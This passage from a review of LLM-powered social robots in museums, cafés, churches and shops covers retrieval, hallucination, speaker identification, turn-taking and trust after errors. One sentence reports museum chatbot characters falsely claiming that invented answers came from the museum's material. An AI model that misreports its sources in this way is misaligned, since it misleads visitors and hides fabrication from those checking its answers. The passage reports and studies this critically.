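3. **Searching.** It computes an embedding for the visitor's question and finds the passages with the most similar ones. The Warsaw system took the closest 20.
4. **Sorting again.** A slower model reads the question together with each of the 20 passages and scores how well they fit. The Warsaw system kept the best three.
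5. **Answering.** The software puts these passages and the question into the prompt, and the language model writes a reply. If one passage lists shows at 11, 2 and 4 and the prompt includes the current time, "at two o'clock" becomes a very likely answer.

A common measure of closeness in the third step is the cosine similarity between the question's embedding *q* and the passage's embedding *p*:

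$$\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. A passage about the history of the planetarium is also close in meaning to the visitor's question but doesn't answer it, so the Warsaw system sorted the passages a second time.

The passages only make the right answer more likely, so the planetarium question can still go wrong in several ways.

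| Failure | What happens to the question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | No document lists the show times, so the model gives a typical one, such as three o'clock | Adding the timetable; a model that admits it doesn't know |
| The search finds the wrong passage | The prompt contains the times of a school workshop, and the robot announces one of them | Better sorting; shorter passages with clear headings |
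| The passage is out of date | The robot reads from the summer timetable in November | An expiry date on each document |
| The model ignores the passage | The passage lists three shows, but the robot says they start every hour | A stronger model; a check of the reply against the passage |

*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot being tested for use on public transport, whose language model had background information about the experiment but not about who was running it. When asked, the model invented names and email addresses, with affiliations that passengers would have found plausible. The team told it not to make up details, but eventually went back to having a person type these answers. Current models differ greatly in how readily they guess, and this should matter most when they haven't been given the facts they need.

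Outdated source passages are harder to catch. A program that compares the robot's reply with its source will approve an answer from an expired summer timetable, because the reply matches the source. In *Conversations with Andrea*, some museum visitors who knew ChatGPT suggested giving the android access to up-to-date information.

A model can also get an answer wrong even when it is given the right text. The model at the Paris hospital did so on more than a quarter of the questions in a separate written test.

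### Search, prompt or further training

RAG is one form of domain adaptation, which means fitting a general model to one setting. For a small place, developers can skip the search and put all the facts in the prompt, as the Paris team did. They can also change the model itself by training it further on local material (fine-tuning).

| | Where the facts are | When the opening hours change | Main weakness |
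|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | In every request to the model | Someone edits the prompt | Long prompts are slow and expensive |
| RAG | In a searchable collection | Someone replaces the document | The search can miss the right passage |
| Further training | In the model's internal weights | Someone trains the model again | There is no passage to check an answer against |

*Next-Gen Museum Guides* (Garello, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025) describes Alter-Ego, a two-armed guide robot in an Italian maritime museum. Whenever the robot entered a new area, its software rewrote the prompt to list the areas already visited and describe the artworks nearby, including their position relative to the robot. This kept the prompt short, which made GPT-4o mini cheaper and faster to use, but the model probably lacked the details when somebody asked about a painting in the previous room.

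Cherakara and colleagues planned to fine-tune FurChat's model to reduce hallucination. Fine-tuning seems a poor way to add facts such as next week's events, because each update would require another round of training. It is better suited to changing how a model responds, and Kucia and colleagues suggest using it to train a model to answer "I don't know".

### A robot guide in a geology museum

*NarraGuide* (Hu, Sato and colleagues, 2025) linked a robot's facts to its position on a map. The robot drove around the University of Wisconsin–Madison's geology museum with a smartphone on a pole. Twenty people aged 19 to 77 toured the museum remotely for 20 minutes, watching the phone's video and talking to the robot. Eleven had visited the museum before.

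To make the map, the researchers scanned the rooms with a laser, marked the exhibits and divided the floor into a grid. They linked each square to an area of the museum and the exhibits nearby. When a visitor asked a question, the software looked up the robot's square and gave GPT-4 an introduction to the current exhibit, a sample conversation about it, and introductions to the neighbouring exhibits. Choosing text by location should reliably retrieve information about the right exhibit, since it doesn't depend on how the visitor words the question.

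The team collected the source text for all 68 exhibits from two guidebooks and the museum's labels, though the tours covered only 23 of them. GPT-4 then wrote the introductions and sample conversations from this material. Any mistake it made at this stage would have become part of the set of facts given to the robot.

Hu and colleagues instructed the model to use only the information provided and reduced the randomness of its replies. It still occasionally gave false information, particularly when people asked about something its text didn't cover. Two participants asked about a coloured rock they saw in the video, and the robot made up an answer. Both believed it had recognised the rock, but the model didn't have the video and was working from the text for that part of the map.

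Eleven participants said they trusted the robot's explanations, some of them because they knew no geology. Six noticed that the information was not completely correct but were still satisfied with it. Like the pupils who hadn't solved the sum themselves, the participants who most needed a guide knew too little to check its explanations well.

The paper gives no error rate. Each participant made about 15 remarks or requests that the researchers classed as museum inquiries, roughly 290 in total, and the system logged them all. A geologist could have checked the answers to find out whether "occasionally" meant one in a hundred or one in ten.

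Ten participants also had trouble telling which item the robot was describing when a case held several. A correct description of galena misinforms someone who is looking at the pyrite beside it, so more accurate text would not solve this problem. Participants suggested that the robot point at the specimen or zoom in on it.

### "Profoundly meaningless"

Developers can reduce invented answers by making the model refuse more often, but this can limit the questions it answers. A major European art museum used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to keep a chatbot that played a historical artist to its sources. Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) report in *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* that the chatbot, which had no robot body, could answer only a small range of questions, and that an influential art critic called the conversations "profoundly meaningless".

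Engstrøm and Løvlie tried different degrees of restriction at the Workers' Museum in Copenhagen, where a group of mannequins represents workers on strike. They used ChatGPT to create three characters with the same historical material, but varied how each handled questions the material didn't cover. Lars gave a fixed reply that he knew nothing about the subject. Jørgen steered the conversation back to a subject in the material. Erik had no rule for such questions. Ten people, two of them museum educators, spoke to the mannequins while a researcher typed their questions and played the answers aloud.

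Most participants preferred Erik. Lars couldn't say what his favourite food was or whether he had any pets. The two educators had worried about false information before the test, but they also much preferred Erik and quickly became frustrated with Lars.

The researchers found no factual errors in the answers to 108 questions, but many of the questions were about the characters' feelings and daily lives, where an invented answer can't easily be wrong. Even if all 108 questions had been factual, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. In ten cases, the characters broke their instructions. They sometimes said an answer came from the museum's material when it did not, so asking a character for its source would not have revealed that the answer was invented.

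Two numbers together describe the trade-off:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{false answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

A robot that answers one easy question correctly and refuses 99 others has an error rate of zero but a coverage of only 1%, so reporting the error rate alone would overstate how well it performs.

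The 34 participants asked Alter-Ego an average of 7.29 questions each, and it answered 3.71 of them, or 51%. It said it didn't have the information for another 31%, which were often ordinary questions such as how fast a ship was, and it failed to understand 17%. After the tour, participants rated the robot's competence at 5.39 out of 7, slightly below the 5.66 they had expected beforehand.

Those three categories leave almost no room for false answers, which would be a remarkable result for GPT-4o mini. But Garello and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the robot responded "in a satisfactory manner", and a fluent false answer might well have met that standard.

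A robot that keeps to its sources can also give answers that don't address the question. In Warsaw, 142 of 727 questions were about the exhibition, but 440 of the answers were, so at least 298 answers were about the exhibition when the question was not. Kucia and colleagues present this as a strength, and it may help publicize the art school. But when another language model graded the answers for relevance, they averaged 2.66 out of 5, and 39% received the lowest score.

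Encouraging a model to be more imaginative may make its answers less accurate. In *Are Frontier Large Language Models Suitable for Q&A in Science Centres?*, Watson, Góes and colleagues (2024) gave 12 visitors' questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, first with a plain prompt and then with one that asked for creative answers. Five experts from the National Space Centre in Leicester rated a selection of the replies. They rated surprising answers as less accurate, and the creative prompt didn't make GPT-4's or Claude's answers more engaging.

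Part of this trade-off comes from applying one rule to every question. Lars could have had a favourite food without misrepresenting the history of the Danish labour movement. FurChat already used stored text for questions about the Robotarium but could talk freely about films and tell jokes. Engstrøm and Løvlie suggest that museums go further by steering conversations towards personal stories and making it clear that these are partly fiction. Some questions are hard to classify. "What do you earn in a week?" sounds like a personal question to a striking worker, but visitors will take the answer as a historical fact.

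### Facts from the robot's camera

Turning the camera's pictures into text is one way to give the model information about what is in front of the robot right now, which no document collection contains. Walker, Ultes and Lison (2023), in *A Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human–Robot Interaction*, had participants take a Pepper robot around an office floor and then ask it about the tour. Pepper took a picture about every 1.5 seconds. A separate program looked for objects from a fixed list and stored each one with its location, the time and the probability that it was really there.

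The researchers compared putting these records into GPT-4's prompt as bare entries, such as "robot | in | hallway", with rewriting them as sentences. Participants, who had seen the rooms themselves, rated how factual the answers were on a five-point scale. GPT-4's answers scored 4.06 with sentences and 3.44 with bare entries, and LLaMA 2's scored 3.68 with sentences. The difference between GPT-4's two scores is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.1), so it is only suggestive.

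Most of the false answers came from objects that the detection program had missed. If it missed a plant, the language model had no record of one and could only answer that it hadn't seen a plant or didn't know. The same problem occurs when a robot's documents lack the information needed to answer a question.

The sentences also had the advantage of expressing the detector's uncertainty in words. GPT-4 used words like "may" and "might" 40 times when given the sentences, compared with 6 times when given the bare entries. In one conversation the robot said it might have seen a plant in Lisa's office but wasn't certain. The doubt in such answers came from a measured probability, whereas the robot that debated electric circuits with Swedish students only acted unsure.

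Vision-language models skip this conversion and accept the picture directly. In Sievers (2026), *The World According to a Social Robot*, Pepper takes a photograph every four seconds and sends the latest one with the person's words to Pixtral 12B, a 2024 model from Mistral. Sievers tried it in five everyday scenes. The robot recognised a bookcase and read the writing on a T-shirt. In the kitchen, it couldn't see what was on the stove because its camera was pointing at the person's face. At a desk, it sometimes noticed a tablet and sometimes a laptop, depending on the angle. These are one researcher's observations, with no count of right and wrong descriptions.

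Pictures also slow the robot down.

| Average response time | With a picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.7 seconds (Pixtral 12B) | 1.3 seconds (Mistral Large) |
| OpenAI | 3.2 seconds (GPT-4o mini) | 1.6 seconds (GPT-4o mini) |

Sievers describes the delay as moderate, based on the 0.4-second difference for Mistral. But that comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the picture. When both conditions used GPT-4o mini, the response time doubled, although the questions and prompts also differed.

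A camera image might have helped the geology robot with the coloured rock. It would at least have given the model something to base its answer on, though identifying a mineral from a phone picture is much harder than recognising a bookcase.

### Shops, hotels and service desks

Hardly anyone has published how often an LLM robot answers customers correctly. *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano, 2026) describes a trial that came close to testing this. In May and June 2025, Kim, the robot head from the memory experiment, spent four or five days each in Stuttgart's tourist office, building authority and city library. It used GPT-4.1 and RAG, with documents on bus timetables, building law and book locations. Visitors spoke to it in 16 languages and in Swabian, the local dialect.

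The researchers collected 49 questionnaires. On a seven-point scale, people rated Kim's usefulness at about 4.5 in the tourist office and library and 3.5 in the building authority, where only seven people replied. Ten people complained about slow answers. The study didn't check whether the bus times or legal information were right. Legal errors matter more, because a wrong answer about planning permission could be expensive.

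Research on sales robots has measured whether people want to buy. Hanschmann, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive LLM-Based Social Robots for Retail Sales Consultations*, compared a factual and an emotional version of a Furhat sales assistant in a laboratory. NIM's *Emotional vs Rational Robot Shopping Assistants*, which apparently describes the same experiment, adds that the robot used GPT-4 to recommend Bluetooth speakers to more than 100 people. The factual version made them more willing to buy. But this doesn't show that the robot's claims were correct, because a false claim, such as an invented battery life of 40 hours, would probably also make people more willing to buy.

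*Enhancing supermarket robot interaction* (2025) measures accuracy only for speech recognition. Forty people read a supermarket dialogue aloud in Dutch or English, with little background noise, and OpenAI's Whisper transcribed it best. The study used a questionnaire to evaluate the answers. A chatbot made of several specialised models did better than a single GPT-4 Turbo agent on all 13 scales, with significant differences on four. The system was not yet running on a robot, but the paper outlines how a robot could use shelf numbers to find products.

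Those shelf numbers would matter to customers. Axelsson and colleagues describe a robot that recommended wine in a supermarket. When a customer asked where a recommended bottle was, the robot could name only its general category, which left two shelves to search. The customer gave up and chose a different wine.

Users in a project with Kiel City Council preferred an LLM robot to an information system on a tablet (Sievers and Russwinkel, 2024, *Project Report*). The *Overview of Dialogue Robot Competition 2023* (2024) describes androids that advised customers in two Japanese travel agencies, using a language model and a search for tourist sights. The organisers assessed both customers' impressions and whether the resulting travel plan was feasible. Feasibility is closer to a test of correctness, since a plan that depends on a closed museum won't work. *Integrating RAG with Face Recognition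 for Personalized Guest Services for Hospitality Industries* (Herman, Ng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hotel receptionist system that recognises guests by face and looks up information for them. There seem to be no published accuracy figures for LLM robots in banks or airports.

Staff at a shop or hotel could get such figures fairly easily, because they already know the right answers. They could ask the robot 100 typical questions at the counter, including some it should refuse, and record whether each reply was correct, false or a refusal. If it answered all 100 and got five wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to tell a usable receptionist from one that regularly gives wrong directions.

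## A café robot and other robots in public places

A list of test questions can show whether a robot can answer correctly, but the tester asks them one at a time, speaks clearly and waits for each reply. Members of the public arrive in groups, talk over the noise of a coffee machine and leave when they get bored. Some come back days later, and some are rude to the robot to see how it reacts.

*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee robot that met most of these people. It was a robot arm with a coffee machine, a touchscreen and loudspeakers, and stood in a university building on weekdays for three weeks. Customers typed in a name and an email address, chose a drink and waited just under three minutes while the robot talked with them.

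A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted each remark by topic. If a customer asked about the progress of their coffee, the software answered from its record of what the arm was doing, which limited the risk of a made-up answer. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, answered everything else. On some days the robot made small talk, and on others it stuck to the task and ignored remarks that didn't seem meant for it.

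The study lost three of its 15 days to mistakes such as a switched-off screen. On the other 12, the robot took 148 orders from 108 customers. The findings are about whether the robot correctly identified whom it was talking to. The study doesn't count false or unsuitable replies, so it can't show how well the model talked.

### Remembering customers by email

After each conversation, Llama wrote a summary, and the software stored it under the customer's email address. If the same address was used again, the robot greeted the person as a returning customer and used the summary as background. The team decided against face recognition because storing people's faces in a public place raises privacy problems.

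Fifteen customers made 40 return visits between them, and the robot recognised the customer on 16 of them. It also once matched a customer to somebody else's address. People had little reason to type carefully, since they got their coffee either way, and 28% of orders came with a junk name or just initials.

The most frequent customer came on 12 days and typed different gibberish each time, so the robot always greeted them as a new customer. This person accounted for at least 11 of the 24 misses. Excluding their visits, the robot recognised about 55% of return visits, which is still poor for a robot designed to serve returning customers.

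*Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble with a scripted Furhat barista, which had no language model, in a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England. Residents identified themselves with loyalty cards, which they lost or lent to each other. A better language model would not have helped either robot with this problem.

RoboCafé's returning customers also said less. The robot answered a median of six remarks on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the novelty had worn off, because return visits were more likely in the third week, when the robot talked only about business, and it answered fewer remarks in that mode. Three customers also made 22 of the 40 return visits.

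### Two speakers in one prompt

In 68 of the 148 orders (46%), the customer had company. Groups said a median of 43 words that the robot responded to, compared with 6 for people on their own. The software counted the people in front of the camera but didn't use the count, and the dialogue model treated all the speech it received as coming from the customer.

Suppose Maya orders a decaf while her friend Tom waits with her. "I've got my driving test at two," Tom says. "You'll be fine," says Maya, "I failed mine twice." The prompt contains the order, Maya's name and both remarks, attributed to a single customer: "I've got my driving test at two. You'll be fine, I failed mine twice." A likely reply from the model is "Third time lucky, Maya!", which mistakes Maya for the person taking the test.

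The recogniser got every word right, so the word error rate is zero. The stored summary could also carry the mistake over to Maya's next visit. Labelling each sentence with its speaker would prevent this.

Identifying who is speaking is difficult even in a laboratory. In *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot*, Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2025) had 30 young adults talk in pairs with a Furhat robot running on GPT-3.5. Each participant first read a sentence aloud so that the software could learn their voice. In group discussions, voice recognition identified the right speaker for 18.4% of utterances and face recognition for 80%.

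Face recognition looks far better, but it gave the wrong name 19.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for voice, which usually gave no name at all. A wrong name is worse than a missing one because the software then attributes Tom's driving test to Maya instead of treating the speaker as unknown.

Fixed seats make it easier for a robot to separate speakers' voices. At the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, the android ERICA sat opposite one or two visitors, with a microphone array between them that picked up each seat separately. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, report 513 interactions with ERICA in six days. GPT-4.1 received a separate history for each speaker. ERICA also invited people to speak one at a time at first, so Lala and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a full group conversation. They collected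 no data at the Expo for privacy reasons, so their statement that recognition mostly worked rests on their own observations.

Addressing a group in the plural may not be enough to make it feel included. German has separate singular and plural words for "you". At a museum in Bonn, Müller, Jeschke and Richert (*Are We Generalizing from the Exception?*, 2025) tested a robot and a screen character that switched to the plural for groups. Visitors were no more satisfied, but the study had only a 63% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers assumed.

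RoboCafé also did not reliably detect when a conversation had ended. When five friends placed five orders within 16 minutes, the software started a new conversation for each order, although the group had been chatting throughout.

### Noise and people who walk away

A robot's microphone in a public place picks up a lot of speech that isn't meant for the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, recorded people around an earlier Johns Hopkins coffee robot with its language model switched off. Groups spoke an average of 68.6 sentences per interaction, and single customers spoke 3.07. These averages fit the published total of 732 sentences only if they cover just the 25 interactions in which the robot made a mistake, so people may have talked less when it made none. Only about half of the sentences concerned the robot or its task.

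Noise also makes it hard to detect the end of a turn. In Stuttgart, visitors switched the robot head Kim's microphone on and off themselves, which avoided this problem. Heisler and colleagues chose this setup because background noise would have kept triggering a microphone that was always on.

A small guide robot in a Japanese shopping mall used a model that predicts from the sound of a voice when the speaker is about to finish. Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues trained the model on conversations with added noise (*A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, 2025). The average response time fell from 2.14 to 1.15 seconds, and visitors found the conversation smoother. However, each version ran for only one day, and only 15 people rated it.

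In a later experiment, in January 2026, a mall robot began some answers with a short phrase to hide the remaining delay. GPT-4o-mini prepared the phrase, often before the visitor had finished speaking, while GPT-4o wrote the full answer. In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation*, Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026) judged 20 of the 251 opening phrases (8%) to be breakdowns. Half of these were fragments. In another breakdown, a visitor asked "Where is UNIQLO?" and the robot replied, "Are you looking for something?"

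| | Delay before the robot's first words | Further gap before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No opening phrase | 2.45 seconds | None |
| Fixed phrase, such as "I see" | 0.94 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| Phrase written by the model | 1.15 seconds | 0.43 seconds |

Visitors' ratings didn't differ significantly between the three. A fixed "I see" starts sooner than the written phrase and can't turn out to be a foolish question, so the written phrase seems hard to justify for a gain of 0.3 seconds in the second gap.

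Many people leave when a robot in a public place fails to hear them. At lunchtime the robot barista in Stockton had trouble hearing and kept repeating itself, and staff said residents would say "oh it doesn't matter" and walk off. The robot served 44 coffees to 32 people in five weeks, and the published counts imply that 24 of them had only one.

RoboCafé stopped answering when its camera no longer detected anyone and closed the conversation soon afterwards. This should prevent it from talking when nobody is there. But the software checked only whether somebody was present, so a friend who stepped forward as the customer left could have continued the customer's conversation.

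### A robot with its sound turned off

One RoboCafé customer discovered the volume control under the counter while playing with it in a group. On two later days, the customer ordered and then turned the sound off, once after telling the robot to stop talking. The software kept generating replies and logging them as spoken. It might have detected the silence through the microphone, but it muted the microphone whenever the robot was supposed to be talking.

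The researchers discarded the recordings made while the sound was off. They don't report changing the robot during the three weeks in response to this or the other breakdowns. They end with four requirements for future robots: keep track of who is taking part, connect memories to the right person, treat a conversation as separate from an order, and check that what the robot does reaches people. These requirements follow from the breakdowns, but nobody has yet tested a robot built to meet them.

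### Three days in a church

RoboCafé's figures cover only people who placed an order, and anyone who refused to be recorded couldn't order. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a much smaller trial that gives a better idea of the people who stay away. The trial used a Furhat robot in a large working church in the UK that is also a visitor attraction.

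| | RoboCafé | Church pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Serving coffee and chatting | Exit survey and questions about the church's history, in six languages |
| Length | 12 days analysed | 3 days |
| Evidence | Video, audio and software logs | One researcher's field notes |
| People counted | 108 customers | None |
| People who didn't use the robot | Not studied | Described, with some of their reasons |

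Some visitors never noticed the robot, which is only a head. Others read the large sign about the research and then left. While they read, people behind them gave up because they didn't want to wait. Tourists leaned on the microphone stand to photograph the building. Some people stared at the robot when it spoke to them, said nothing and walked on.

Two visitors explained why they stayed away from the robot. One happily talked to ChatGPT on a phone but didn't want to be seen using "AI in public". The other worried about disturbing the quiet and being looked at.

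For *A blessing or a burden?*, Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) interviewed 15 church workers, including volunteers, before the pilot. One suggested that a robot might suit visitors who find talking to a person intimidating, because it wouldn't judge them. But these two visitors were uncomfortable about bystanders judging them, and a robot in the middle of a church makes that worse. Another worker imagined visitors thinking, "who cares about the chapel? There's a robot in here."

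Some people who did use the robot held up a phone to film it, which hid their faces from its camera. Others mistook the microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up, which spoiled the audio. Blair and colleagues recommend gluing the microphone down, labelling it and using a simpler sign. They also suggest adding a screen that shows what the robot has heard.

One group of visitors kept steering the conversation off topic. The church had requested a rule for ending such conversations, so the robot ended this one, and one of the visitors called the robot, which had a female-sounding voice, "a whore". The rule prevented further off-topic talk, but it may have come across as a snub.

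### "I love you, too"

Robots, too, can break the norms of a place. Axelsson and colleagues collected six vignettes, short accounts of failures from their own work and visits. In one, a researcher was preparing for a panel discussion at a university, where a colleague had brought a robot from a technology museum. When the researcher greeted the robot in the noisy room and asked what it could do, it answered, "I love you, too."

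The researcher laughed, but later thought the remark could have counted as harassment if the robot's programmer, who was standing beside them, had said it. The vignette doesn't include the transcript the model received. The reply fits "I love you", so the speech recogniser probably produced something similar.

If so, the model gave a coherent answer to the wrong words. But "I love you, too" would be an odd reply from a museum robot even if the visitor had said "I love you". The soft toy Gabbo made the opposite mistake when it answered a child's "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines. Better speech recognition would have prevented the museum robot's reply, while a prompt or filter that rules out declarations of love would also work when a visitor says "I love you" as a joke.

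The other vignettes have different causes, and they need different repairs.

| What happened | Where it probably went wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A museum robot answered a greeting with "I love you, too" | Speech recognition, then the language model | Ask again when the sound is poor; rule out such replies |
| A conference robot hit a visitor with its arm while talking | Movement | Keep the arms still when somebody is within reach |
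| A transport robot made up details of an experiment and its researchers | Language model | Supply the facts, or give a fixed answer |
| An interview robot couldn't understand people's names | Speech recognition | Let people type their names |
| A robot in a rest home asked such a long question that the listener said "Huh?" | Language model | Shorter replies |
| A wine robot couldn't say where a bottle was | Missing shelf data | Add shelf locations |

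A conference visitor was standing close to the robot to read a list of options on its tablet. As the visitor scrolled through the list, the robot gestured while speaking and its arm hit them. It didn't hurt, but the robot kept talking without acknowledging the collision. A better language model wouldn't have prevented the collision, and it couldn't have apologised unless a sensor had reported it.

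The language model alone produced the transport robot's made-up content, and no passenger heard it. The robot even added research questions that nobody had asked about.

### What an anecdote can establish

Axelsson and colleagues argue that researchers should publish such episodes because questionnaires and success rates tend to miss them; a satisfaction score, for example, wouldn't show that a robot had hit somebody. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, add that journals and conferences give researchers little incentive to submit failures, so research groups repeat each other's mistakes. The two papers share an author, Hannah Pelikan, and both draw mainly on their authors' own experience, so their support for this view is not fully independent.

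Small trials can easily miss rare failures, which is another reason to publish any that researchers notice. If a robot says something seriously inappropriate in one conversation out of 1,000, a trial with 148 conversations, as many as RoboCafé had orders, would have an 86% chance of missing it. A shopping centre with 200 conversations a day would get about one a week. If researchers report only what their planned measurements pick up, the centre's managers may not learn of the problem until it happens there.

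But one episode doesn't show how often something happens. Nobody knows how many people the museum robot had talked to before it said "I love you, too", so the vignette can't show whether it was more prone to such remarks than other robots, or whether a repair would make them rarer. People also remember and retell the strangest episodes, although duller failures, such as an unhelpful answer about opening hours, are probably much more common. Axelsson and colleagues say they are not trying to generalise, and intend vignettes to supplement measurements.

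The three researchers in the mall experiment measured a breakdown rate with little extra work, by reading 251 opening phrases and labelling the breakdowns. If the phrases are independent, the true rate is probably between 5% and 12%, a range another team could compare with its own robot's rate. A description of a single incident would be more useful if it included the transcript, the model's name and the number of conversations in which nothing similar happened. RoboCafé's software logged every remark and reply, so its researchers could still count the unsuitable ones.

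## How people react to a robot's errors, and whether the robot can tell

Researchers found most of the errors in these studies after the conversations, by reading logs or watching videos. A robot that detected an error during the conversation might be able to correct it. One possible clue to an error is the person's reaction, which depends partly on what they expected from the robot.

### What people expect from a robot that talks well

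In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) compared a robot with a text chatbot and a voice assistant. All three used text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model also used in the Swedish conversations in Stockholm. Each of the 32 participants did one kind of task with all three: learning to make a café drink, haggling over a second-hand item, choosing what to pack for a trip or making up a story. The robot was a Pepper, and the voice assistant was the same Pepper behind a black screen, so both had the same microphone, speech recogniser and voice.

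People had the most failures (interruptions, mishearings and hallucinations combined) with the hidden Pepper, fewer with the visible one and the fewest with text. The hidden and visible robots used the same hardware, so seeing the robot probably prevented some failures. Participants said they could tell when the visible Pepper had finished speaking because it lowered its arms or tilted its head, whereas with the voice alone they had to guess when to speak.

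Six people preferred the robot for learning to make a drink, because they could ask questions while their hands were busy. Four of those who haggled thought it built rapport best.

The robot was less popular for the other two tasks. One person complained of "a lot of fluff" in its packing advice, and it told another that they could ski on a baking tray. Four people felt uncomfortable inventing a story while the robot looked at them. One said "more random stuff" because the robot seemed to be waiting. Overall, people were more satisfied with text than with voice, and marginally more satisfied with text than with the robot.

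Pepper's gestures also disappointed people. One participant found them random and "kind of creepy" in a robot that spoke so well. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's fluent language made people expect equally sophisticated movement. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they had no robot with scripted speech for comparison, so Pepper's humanlike body alone may have raised the expectations.

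### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

If expressive movement raises expectations, an expressive robot might lose more trust when it makes a mistake. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, a study of 50 men. They measured the men's reported trust, how much the robot influenced their decisions, their brain activity, and their levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding.

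In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, a hidden operator controlled Pepper from a script, so no language model was involved. Half of the men met a Pepper that made eye contact, nodded and gestured, and the other half met a motionless one. In each of three rounds, the man chatted with Pepper for four minutes, then chose an item for survival on a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the man could change his mind.

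The first two rounds contained no errors. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked the man to repeat himself.

Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after the errors, according to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Trust also fell, but accounts differ on whether expressiveness made the fall worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and more steeply with the expressive robot, while Drexel's account describes a sharp drop whether or not the robot was expressive. The researchers' own article, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), supports Drexel's account. It reports that errors damaged trust and influence either way, and that expressiveness changed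 how people's brains handled the errors.

Activity in brain regions involved in reasoning about other people rose only when the expressive robot made errors. Oxytocin rose with both versions, but men with more oxytocin reliably trusted the robot less only when it was the expressive one. The researchers interpret the hormone as a sign of vigilance. These analyses were exploratory, with about 25 men in each group, and a correlation can't show that oxytocin caused the distrust.

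Pepper's influence may also have fallen without any loss of trust, because it gave illogical reasons in the third round and a sensible listener should follow bad arguments less often. To measure lasting damage to trust, the researchers would need to see whether people kept rejecting Pepper's advice once it was good again. Tiredness could also have contributed, since the errors came at the end of a two-and-a-half-hour session. A check with the rounds in varied order gave a result in the same direction, but Topoglu and colleagues describe its support as small.

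Some older studies were more favorable to faulty robots. The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) describes an experiment in which people found a robot that made mistakes more likeable than a flawless one. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) reports that expressiveness can make people trust an assistant robot more, even if it makes mistakes. These results don't necessarily conflict with the Drexel study, because someone can like a faulty robot without taking its advice.

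### Sixteen hours of conversation

If people respond to a robot's errors much as they would to a rude person, software might be able to detect the response. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) organised a competition to test this, described in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*. They supplied nearly 16 hours of data from 101 conversations between 42 people and LLM-powered devices. Only 3 hours and 44 minutes involved a social robot. The rest came from a smart speaker, so the results mostly concern a device without a face.

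Two people watched the recordings and marked 414 errors by the device, such as interrupting, not responding or giving an unsuitable reply. Separately, they marked 224 moments when a user seemed to want to correct the device, typically by interrupting it. The competition had one contest for each type of event.

To protect privacy, the organisers released measurements instead of the recordings.

| Input | What the software measured | Number of features |
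|---|---|---|
| Face | Which facial muscles moved, and how strongly | 35 |
| Head | Position and rotation | 6 |
| Voice | Qualities such as loudness and pitch, 100 times a second | 25 |
| Speech | Who was talking, the number of words, the recogniser's confidence, and an embedding of the words | 515 |

The organisers built a baseline detector for each contest. It examined three seconds at a time, moving forward in half-second steps. An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped a marked event, with a second's tolerance at either end. The organisers ranked teams by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed events:

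$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of events detected, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of events missed. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Baseline result | Device's errors | User's attempts to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-second windows containing an event | 11.35% | 3.33% |
| Windows classified correctly | 83% | 97% |
| Events detected | 39.5% | 29.0% |
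| False alarms | 163 | 97 |
| F1 score | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The last score is 0.29 in the paper's text, but 0.13 fits the other figures. The 0.29 may be the detection rate, copied by mistake.

Nine teams registered and two submitted detectors. Both beat the baseline in each contest, but Cao and colleagues don't report the winning scores.

### Why most of the alarms were false

An accuracy of 97% doesn't show that a detector works if only 3.33% of windows contain an attempt to correct the device, because a detector that never raises an alarm would also be right about 97% of the time. For the device's own errors, never raising an alarm would have been right in about 89% of windows, more than the baseline's 83%.

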